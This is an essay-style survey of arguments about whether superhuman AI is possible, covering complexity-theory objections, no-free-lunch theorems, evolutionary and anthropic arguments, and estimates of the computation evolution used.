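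Guerzhoy discusses how someone might repair the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The repair would require defining "human-like" precisely enough for mathematics, then showing that the resulting distribution is hard to learn. One idea is to look for a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as the worst case. For instance, people can encrypt messages with a secret key, and no learning program could predict the encrypted text without the key, but neither could another person. The problem may become much easier if the data include the steps people write down on paper, and if the data include a computer program for the same procedure, a learner can use that.

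Work in van Rooij's own field gives a further reason to doubt the formal problem. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) describes how critics attack theories of human reasoning for requiring the brain to do intractable calculations. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* sensibly recommends looking for the smallest change that would make such a theory tractable. Children learn to behave like people from quite limited experience, so a definition of learning that makes this intractable has probably left something out, such as the regularities in human behaviour or the abilities that children are born with. If children's learning depends mostly on those inborn abilities, engineers would need some substitute for them.

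Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the original paper. His workshop paper from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts objections to language models into five kinds: that human-level language is uncomputable, that it is intractable, that it can't be learned from a feasible amount of data, that the models can't represent it, and that it isn't a computation at all. He finds that a surprising number of the objections are really about learning, including some that sound stronger.

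Guerzhoy also points out that arguments from intractability assume that P and NP differ, and thinks this may beg the question against anyone who believes that people are physical systems. The Earth produced people by a physical process. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened, and Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P and NP differ than accept the unlikely event. But his reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that producing human-level minds isn't one of the hard cases. This explanation is consistent with the widely held conjecture that P and NP differ, although evolution's search could still have taken a great deal of computation.

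### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to challenge the possibility of a general learner. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one for learning from examples and another for optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem. According to the first, every learning method predicts unseen cases equally well when its performance is averaged over all possible problems.

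For example, two forecasters see whether it is dry (D) or rainy (R) on two days and have to predict the third. One always predicts the same weather as on day 2, and the other always predicts the opposite.

| Weather on days 1, 2 and 3 | "Same as day 2" | "Opposite of day 2" |
|---|---|---|
| D D D | Right | Wrong |
| D D R | Wrong | Right |
| D R D | Wrong | Right |
| D R R | Right | Wrong |
| R R R | Right | Wrong |
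| R R D | Wrong | Right |
| R D R | Wrong | Right |
| R D D | Right | Wrong |

Each forecaster is right in four of the eight cases. No other method would do better, because for any weather on the first two days, the list contains one case with a dry third day and one with a rainy third day.

Now suppose that in this climate the weather never changes twice in three days. This rules out D R D and R D R. If the other six cases are equally likely, the first forecaster is right four times out of six and the second only twice. The first has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, whose design suits the structure of natural images.

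The problems that people care about are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems. For example, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 binary digits, and therefore 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules that answer yes or no to every string. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of these rules have a description of 1,000 binary digits or less. Almost all the others are like long lists of coin tosses, with no pattern to find, so an average over all possible problems is in effect an average over noise.

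People do no better than chance on noise either. If the theorem ruled out general intelligence in machines, it would rule it out in people too. The theorem does show that no learner can be good at every conceivable problem, so "general" has to mean general across the kinds of problem found in our world. The definition of superhuman AI already has this restriction, because it refers to the intellectual tasks that people do. The theorem also gives no reason to think that people have the best possible inductive bias for those tasks.

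### Limits that apply to people too

Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that complexity theory is a more reliable guide than vague ideas of intelligence to what AI can do. But hardness is a property of problems, regardless of who tries to solve them. If a computer can efficiently simulate a brain, any problem too hard for all computers is also too hard for people.

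Computational hardness could still limit how far machines surpass people. In an exhaustive search for a solution to 3-SAT, each extra variable doubles the work. In the same time, a machine a million times as fast as a person can handle only about 20 more variables, and one a billion times as fast only about 30 more. If the person can manage 20 variables, the faster machine can manage about 50. That gain is small for a billionfold increase in speed, but it still makes the machine clearly superhuman at the task.

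Many tasks don't require a perfect solution. Selman and colleagues place games like Go in a class of problems, called EXP-complete, that mathematicians have proved to lie outside P. The proof concerns a version with boards of every size. Programs beat the best Go players without solving the game, because the players can't solve it either.

Mathematics is a more impressive example. Searching for a formal proof of limited length would become efficient if P = NP. *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* emphasises that open questions are hard to settle, and disputes the impression that automation is about to transform mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The AI solved fewer than 10%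 of the problems it was given, so open questions are indeed hard to settle. But the problems it did solve had defeated mathematicians, so their difficulty didn't keep machines at the human level.

Fortnow had expected AI to provide many of the benefits of P = NP without any proof that P = NP, but he admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he was too cautious. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and within five years it was finding proofs itself.

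### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P and NP differ, 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it might still have an algorithm fast enough for many purposes. With n variables, an algorithm that took n^(log₂ n) steps would need about 2 × 10¹³ steps for 100 variables, or five and a half hours at a billion steps a second. To show that problems are harder than this, researchers had to make a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

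In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ETH is false, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time, leaving out a polynomial factor, as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

where O(...) hides a constant multiplier. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough n it is smaller than cn, whatever c is. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered.

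The new algorithm has no practical use. If we ignore the hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only when the number of variables has 78 digits. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the party example). No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the SAT solvers that engineers already use.

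The refutation matters more to theorists, who had used ETH to argue that many other problems are hard. For example, if ETH were true, no algorithm could find k people who all know each other in a group of n much faster than by checking every set of k people. This conclusion and many others have lost their support, including those that relied on a stronger version of ETH, which is now also known to be false. The problems may still be hard, because a proof that a problem is hard if ETH is true implies nothing about the problem if ETH is false.

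Whether P = NP is still an open question. Fortnow also notes that the new algorithm gives no improvement for some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. The refutation of ETH therefore doesn't affect arguments that assume only that P and NP differ, or that randomised algorithms can't quickly solve every problem in NP. The Ingenia Theorem is one of these arguments, but the refutation doesn't close its gap between arbitrary and human data either.

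ETH was one of several conjectures that AI settled that autumn. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains his notes from two years earlier on why he believed three of them, along with an update on what had happened since.

| Conjecture | What it says | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
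| APSP | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough if distances are whole numbers |
| ETH | 3-SAT takes exponential time | False |
| Unique Games | Even approximate solutions to certain problems are hard to find | True |

Gasarch's main evidence for the first three was that many people had looked for better algorithms without success. He wanted a deeper reason but had none. Fortnow was similarly careful in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), writing that researchers couldn't be completely confident in assumptions such as the stronger version of ETH, but that nobody was likely to disprove them soon.

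The strength of this evidence, like that of a drug trial that finds no harm, depends on how likely the search was to find a faster algorithm if one existed. Nobody knows how likely that was, because such an algorithm may depend on an idea that hasn't occurred to anyone.

The four conjectures don't show that three-quarters of such conjectures are false, because they are not a random sample and two failed by a very small margin. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only 1.6% less than n². Gasarch also has a better reason to believe that P and NP differ than he had for the other conjectures, because a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

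An argument against superhuman AI can rest on an unproved conjecture, but it is no more certain than the conjecture, and it also needs evidence that the conjecture applies to the abilities in question. Suppose someone is 97% sure that P and NP differ, and thinks there is a 10% chance that human abilities are too hard to learn if they do. Her probability for this barrier is then 9.7%. A proof that P and NP differ would raise it only to 10%, so a sceptic would do better to look for evidence that human abilities are among the hard cases.

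## Evolution as evidence that intelligence can be built

Complexity theory hasn't shown how hard it is to find a program with human abilities. But evolution found human brains without planning or understanding anything, which suggests that the search isn't impossibly hard. Engineers can copy evolution's method, speed it up or improve on it, so perhaps they can produce human-level intelligence too. Unlike Chalmers's emulation argument, this one doesn't require anyone to copy a finished brain.

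### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He observed that evolution and engineering both search through many possible designs, and both save effort by working in stages. For a device with 30 parts and two options for each, testing every combination would take about a billion trials, but perfecting three groups of ten parts separately would take only about 3,000. Moravec concluded that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". He compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, and within a few decades aircraft far surpassed these animals.

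One weakness of this comparison is that evolution ran for billions of years across a whole planet. A search that was feasible at that scale could still take too long for any engineer.

Moravec thought the main obstacle was a lack of computing power, since the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to see as well as people do. A critic, probably the AI pioneer John McCarthy, responded to a similar paper by Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). The critic doubted that even a billion times more power would be enough without better ideas, but thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, so the two disagreed only about what was missing.

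Chalmers later set out the argument as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The first premise shows only that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Moravec's conclusion, that designing it isn't impossibly difficult, is about what is technically possible in principle. Chalmers's conclusion implies that AI will be technically possible within centuries, which is what he means by "before long". Moravec gave earlier dates. In 1976 he suggested that machines might match people by the next decade, and Moravec (2003) expected this before 2050. He based such dates on trends in computing power, and human evolution supports neither date. None of these conclusions is about surpassing people, which requires a further argument.

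Chalmers notes that someone could reject the second premise by arguing that evolution needed supernatural help, a history too complex for anyone to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore suggests adding to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which for him also excludes extraordinary luck. This makes the second premise more plausible, but the first now goes beyond what anyone has observed, because fossils show that people evolved but not how much luck it took.

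### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In one, evolution's success shows that intelligence isn't extremely hard to find, so engineers will probably find it by some method. In the other, engineers get it by running an artificial version of evolution on fast computers. Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve.

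The fact that people exist doesn't show that intelligence is likely to evolve on a planet with life. Even if it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets, everyone who wonders how likely it was will live on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes have observers.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection effects. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group they count themselves as belonging to. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

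Suppose 10²² planets have life, and intelligence evolves on either one in 100 of them or one in 10²⁰. Someone initially gives each hypothesis a 50% chance, and her reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved.

| | One planet in 100 | One planet in 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of planets with intelligence | 10²⁰ | 100 |
| Share of evolved observers who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
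| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | Almost 100% | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |

Under SSA, she has learned nothing, because every observer would make the same discovery on either hypothesis. Under SIA, the odds of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 10¹⁸, because it implies 10¹⁸ times as many observers like her. She would get the same factor if someone had picked the Earth at random from all the planets with life and only then discovered that intelligence had evolved there.

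Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Before the people learn their room numbers, SSA gives heads and tails equal probabilities, whereas SIA makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Someone then learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads but had a 1% chance if it landed tails. SSA now makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, and SIA makes the two equally likely.

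SIA strongly supports the evolutionary argument, but it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence. In the example with the planets, fossils that made the rarer kind of intelligence a trillion times as probable would still leave odds of a million to one against it. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain of it. Some philosophers accept this consequence, but it is a good reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on SIA.

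SIA can also count against AI. If intelligent life is common, something must explain why we see no sign of it, and SIA favours explanations in which many civilisations like ours arise but never spread to other stars. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that this should lower our confidence in very powerful AI, because such AI would make interstellar travel easier. Shulman and Bostrom reply that SIA also makes it much more likely that we live in a computer simulation, in which case we can infer little from the empty sky. Their reply may save the evolutionary argument, but it does little to make SIA more attractive.

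### What the history of life adds

People who accept only the self-sampling assumption (SSA) can still learn from the parts of evolutionary history that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Observers will always find that each step leading to them happened at least once, but they won't necessarily find that the same ability evolved independently in other branches of life. If they do, that is evidence that the ability is fairly easy to evolve.

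The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Since then, octopuses have separately evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked bowl, probes the bowl, retreats to its lair several times, and finally pulls the cork. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately from people. An untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to get food out of a tube. Going from a primitive nervous system to this kind of intelligence evidently doesn't take extraordinary luck.

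But all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, so luck could have played a part in how those systems arose. The ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, just as the many kinds of eye that evolved separately all use proteins and genes from a common ancestor. And the intelligence of crows and octopuses may work in a way that evolution couldn't have extended to the human level, as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks.

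No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that doing so is hard. The first species to succeed may prevent others from following, and humans have wiped out all the other hominids.

Some kinds of luck wouldn't matter to engineers. If the difficult step was the origin of life or the way cells obtain energy, engineers can skip it because computers run on electricity. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that human intelligence required extraordinary luck. She assigns 40% to steps before the first nervous systems, 10% to the steps from there to crows and octopuses, and 10% to later ones. If only luck after the first nervous systems matters to engineers, their chance of facing such a barrier is 20%. If the evidence from other animals rules out luck in the middle period, this falls to 10/90, or about 11%.

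The timing of evolution provides another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, which is close to the total time the Earth can support life (about 5.5 billion years on recent estimates). There is no obvious reason why the typical time intelligence takes to evolve should be close to a planet's habitable lifetime. If the typical time were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets like the Earth never produce intelligence.

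The economist Robin Hanson used lock-picking to show what else the timing implies. In his example, people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Even a lock that would normally take a million years takes successful people about a quarter of an hour on average, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. The time left over tends to be about as long as the time between one hard lock and the next, so a long time left over suggests that there were few hard locks.

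Carter and Hanson call a step in evolution hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. If intelligence requires n hard steps in order, each with a constant chance of happening per year, and the planet is habitable for a time T, then among the planets that succeed, the fraction that do so by time t is approximately

(t / T)ⁿ.

If T is 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, t/T is 0.8.

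| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish at least this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

A history with a hundred hard steps is very unlikely, though one with seven is quite possible. But the formula doesn't depend on how hard each step is, so a single step with a one in 10²⁰ chance would fit the record as well as a much easier one. The timing therefore can't show that human intelligence was likely to evolve.

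If the evolution of human intelligence took seven hard steps and the last had just happened, the chance that any of the other six fell within the last 6 million years would be about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there was probably at most one hard step after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. A sceptic can still hold that this one step produced whatever makes people special and that engineers will never reproduce it, but can no longer appeal to a long series of lucky accidents since that split.

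### The cost of running evolution again

The version of the argument that relies on artificial evolution also needs computers fast enough to run it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the required speed by counting neurons. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about one to ten billion arithmetic operations, depending on the level of detail. They concluded that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ in total. (Their lowest inputs actually give 10³⁴ per second.) The fastest computer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a century of progress at the pace they assumed would have brought computers only to the bottom of the published range.

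Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a better-known estimate while studying how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would greatly speed up economic growth. She assumed that our average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, whose brain might perform 10,000 operations per second, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. That gives 10²⁵ operations per second. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

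10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra calls this the evolution anchor. She gave it only a 10% chance of being the best guide to the computation required with the methods of 2020, and thought there was an 80% chance that less would be enough. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt, works from solar energy instead of counting animals. It gives upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰, depending on whether animals turned energy into computation as efficiently as the human body or the human brain. All these figures are very rough, but it is reassuring that such different methods gave similar answers.

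There are good reasons to think engineers could produce intelligence with much less computation than it would take to simulate evolution. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Selection often didn't favor intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and a clever animal may be eaten before it has learned anything useful. Engineers could use smaller populations, select directly for reasoning, and avoid known fatal mutations. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and had no way to tell which.

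The estimates may also be too low, because they leave out the animals' surroundings. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) points out that training a program to play Go requires simulating the board as well as the player. Sempere notes that the video game Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second, while a weather supercomputer performs 6 × 10¹⁶ and still simulates only the atmosphere.

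Either would be negligible next to the 10²⁵ operations per second in Cotra's estimate. Even a simulated world that needed a million times the weather supercomputer's computing power would add less than 1%. The extra computation becomes a serious problem only if each animal needs detailed surroundings of its own. If simulating a worm's surroundings took a million times as much computation as simulating its brain, the total would be about 10⁴⁷ operations. A reply to Sempere in the discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that AI could instead play fairly simple games for a very long time. Nobody knows whether simple games would be enough to produce general intelligence.

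Luck could add far more to the computation needed than simulating the surroundings does. If only one planet in 10²⁰ produces intelligence, engineers might have to repeat the whole process 10²⁰ times, which would take about 10⁶¹ operations. The selection effect therefore casts doubt on the estimate of the computation needed, as well as on the assumption that intelligence was easy to evolve.

Today's training runs are far below these totals. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a newer model, probably Claude Mythos 5, but this figure is a guess.

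| | Operations |
|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 (Cotra) | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Animal brains since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 200 trillion times the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take another 20 years to reach 10⁴¹, but such growth is unlikely to last that long because training runs would need 100 trillion times as much computation as today's.

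### Whether the cost matters if engineers use other methods

Cotra estimates that training Grok 4 took as much computation as the world's animals perform in 50 seconds, and that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took less than one second's worth. If AI needed as much computation as evolution did to reach a given ability, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny creatures like jellyfish. Engineers have evidently found ways to produce at least some abilities with far less computation than evolution used.

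The comparison slightly favors engineers, because language models learn from text that people wrote, and the 5 × 10²⁶ operations don't include the work evolution did to produce those people. But engineers don't have to repeat that work, so leaving it out matters little to whether they can build AI that matches people. It may matter more to whether AI can go beyond what people have already discovered.

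The estimate can serve only as an upper limit. Karnofsky defends Cotra's approach in this spirit in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If rerunning evolution would work and would take 10⁴¹ operations, then building intelligence requires no more than that. A sceptic who objects that 10⁴¹ operations is impractical has ruled out only this method. Engineers might find another that needs fewer operations, just as they built aircraft without repeating the evolution of birds.

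But if rerunning evolution takes too much computation, the case for technical possibility rests on the claim that engineers can find intelligence with less. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this claim has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that people who were confident enough in engineers' ability wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution. The argument is most useful to someone who thinks engineers are good at finding shortcuts but worries that there may be nothing to find.

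### Whether being human is evidence against superintelligence

Reasoning about observers can also produce an argument against AI. Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that we should expect to be fairly typical observers. If superintelligent minds will one day account for most of the conscious experience in the universe, we should be surprised to find ourselves with human minds. Pereira concludes that this future will probably not happen.

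SSA alone is not enough for this argument, because animals vastly outnumber people, so a randomly chosen conscious observer probably wouldn't be human in the first place. Pereira therefore adds what he calls the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. It treats each moment of experience as a random sample, but gives more weight to larger minds, in proportion to how much consciousness they contain. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, even though there are more countries than oceans. The argument then has three premises:

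1. If people create one superintelligent AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, they will account for most conscious experience.
3. By the new assumption, superintelligent AIs probably don't account for most conscious experience.

So people will probably not create superintelligent AI. By "superintelligent" Pereira means what Chalmers calls AI++.

For example, suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a future in which AI accounts for 99.9% of all conscious experience, and a 50% chance to one in which all of it is human. They would have a 0.1% chance of being human in the first future and a 100% chance in the second. By Pereira's reasoning, finding that they are human should lower the probability they give to the future with AI from 50% to about 0.1%.

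SIA cancels this effect completely. The future with AI contains 1,000 times as much experience, so SIA makes it 1,000 times as likely at first, and taking account of being human then returns the odds to where they started. The same happens in the coin toss when someone learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. So the argument works only if readers reject SIA as well as accept the new assumption.

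Pereira defends his reasoning with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. In an experiment, three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others receive one several centuries later. Somebody who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one. This seems right, but everyone in the example knows how many people there will be, whereas the number of future minds is in dispute in the argument about AI. SIA gives the same answer as Pereira about the emeralds, so the example is no reason to prefer his approach.

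Another difficulty is that the self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not determine the correct reference class, the set of minds with which people should compare themselves. Pereira includes every conscious being in all of space and time, but if the class included only evolved minds, being human would provide no evidence about how many artificial minds there will be.

It is also unclear whether the new assumption makes people typical, as Pereira intended. Suppose consciousness is proportional to the computation a brain performs. On Cotra's figures, even if 7 billion people had been alive throughout the last 10,000 years, their brains would have performed only about 0.002% of the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Pereira could reply that worms aren't conscious, or that consciousness increases faster than computation. He admits that the question is open and suggests that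 a measure from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, might help settle it.

Pereira considers two objections to his premises. The first is that future computers might simulate vast numbers of human-level minds, so people would be typical after all. He replies that a simulated world must be simpler or slower than the world containing the computer, so it would probably contain fewer minds. The second is that AI might not be conscious, as John Searle argued. Pereira answers that individual neurons don't understand anything either, and that even Searle allows that a machine built like a brain could be conscious. This answer leaves a large gap, because engineers might build superintelligent machines that aren't conscious.

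The new assumption also helps the evolutionary argument. If human-level minds were very rare in a universe full of animals, being human would again be surprising, so Pereira expects intelligence to evolve fairly often where there is animal life. This gives anyone who accepts his reasoning some reason to believe that evolving intelligence isn't extremely hard, which Shulman and Bostrom couldn't infer from our existence under SSA.

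Pereira says he hasn't identified any particular obstacle to superintelligence. People might destroy themselves before they build it, for example, or find it much harder than they expect. His argument is about how much conscious superintelligence there will be, so even if it is sound, superhuman AI could still be possible in every sense but remain rare, unconscious or unbuilt.

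## Whether there is room above human intelligence

If engineers could copy a brain, or achieve by another method what evolution did, they would have a machine as intelligent as a person. That wouldn't show that they could build a more intelligent one, since people might already be close to the limit. The argument for superhuman AI therefore needs the further premise that there is room above human intelligence, and superintelligence requires far more room than superhuman AI does.

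### Ceilings on particular tasks

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) leaves no room for superhuman play, because a careful child can play it perfectly. Each of the nine squares can be empty or hold either mark, so there are at most 3⁹, or 19,683, positions, and a few rules are enough to play well in all of them. A Go board has 361 points, which allows up to 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. Nobody plays Go perfectly, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

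AI Impacts mentions everyday tasks in which people already get most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number. A machine could do these faster or more cheaply, but not much better. Chance also limits performance, since no amount of intelligence would let anyone correctly predict fair coin tosses more than half the time.

The amount of room above human ability therefore differs from task to task, and AI Impacts admits that it has seen no careful accounting of how much there is overall. Go alone shows that some tasks have room. It is harder to tell whether there is much room in science, planning, persuasion and other work that people care about more than board games.

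### What held brains back

Natural selection favored intelligence only where it helped people reproduce. Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, points out that the human brain had to fit through the birth canal, be mobile and run on very little energy. Understanding algebraic number theory had no survival value, so he sees no reason to think brains are anywhere near the physical limit for abilities like this.

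Sotala's review of research on human expertise, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, describes further constraints on the brain. Neurons send signals slowly, the channels that carry their electrical currents are unreliable, and a brain with more neurons has to spend a larger share of its volume on wiring. Not all of these constraints are unique to biology, since large computers also spend much of their energy moving data between their parts.

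In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) goes further and argues that selection hardly favoured innovation at all. Our ancestors lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no technical progress, so in a typical generation nobody benefited from innovation. He infers that brains evolved to preserve what earlier generations knew. This is speculative, because some innovations, such as a better hunting plan, leave no trace for archaeologists to find. But if he is right, selection put little or no direct pressure on the ability that matters most in science.

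In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). He thought we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we were best suited to it. The claim is plausible because evolution is slow compared with history. People went from the first farms to computers in about 10,000 years, or some 400 generations, which is little time for brains to change. A species whose intelligence rose gradually would start a civilisation soon after it became able to, before it could evolve much further.

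Deutsch's history is a problem for this argument. If people could already think as well as we do long before they farmed, a lack of intelligence wasn't what delayed civilisation, and they may have been well above the minimum intelligence it required when it began. Even if they were near the minimum, that wouldn't show that the maximum is far away.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives some evidence about whether intelligence can exceed the human level. The human brain is only about four times as large, but humans can do vastly more. Sotala reports that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky infers from this that gains in intelligence don't always require exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky also doubts that size explains everything. Selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if size were the whole explanation, the change from chimpanzee to human should have taken much less time. If a fourfold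 increase and some reorganisation made so much difference, it would be odd if no further change could help, although this is only one case.

### Faster hardware and more copies

AI Impacts quotes a summary of Bostrom's comparison between the parts of brains and the parts of computers.

| | Brain | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second of one component | Hundreds | 2 billion | About 10 million times |
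| Speed of signals | Hundreds of metres per second | 300 million metres per second | About a million times |
| Size | Limited by the skull | Up to a warehouse | No fixed ratio |

A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time.

These figures show that neurons work far below the speed that physics allows. They don't show that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person, because a neuron may combine signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons work at once, whereas one tick of a processor does very little.

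Whether a faster mind is more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence. Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, from quality superintelligence, which thinks much better. Chalmers doesn't count speed as intelligence. Suppose a machine gives the same answers as a good engineer, but a thousand times faster. It surpasses the engineer at any task with a deadline, and if it costs less, it also surpasses the engineer by AI Impacts' definition. If only the quality of the final answer counts, the two are equal.

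A thousand copies of the engineer would outperform any one engineer, but perhaps not a company with a thousand engineers. They would fall well short of the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence.

### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) rejects the idea of a level of intelligence above ours. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities, not a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly expects machines to have bundles of abilities unlike ours, and considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. The computer scientist Alan Bundy takes a similar view of intelligence in *Smart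 Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017). He predicts a "zoo" of machines that each do one kind of work, though he accepts that AGI is possible in principle.

But two minds can be comparable even if intelligence has many dimensions. Let aᵢ be an AI's score on task i and hᵢ the score of the best person at that task. The AI is superhuman if

aᵢ ≥ hᵢ for virtually every task i, and aᵢ is clearly greater than hᵢ for some.

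This requires a way to measure performance on each task, but not a common scale for all of them. Russell likewise replies in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension. He adds that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees.

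Kelly could answer that such all-round superiority is improbable. If two minds had independent scores on 20 abilities, the first would beat the second on all of them about once in a million tries. But mental abilities aren't independent, since people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Engineers can also keep improving whatever a system does badly, rather than picking one design at random.

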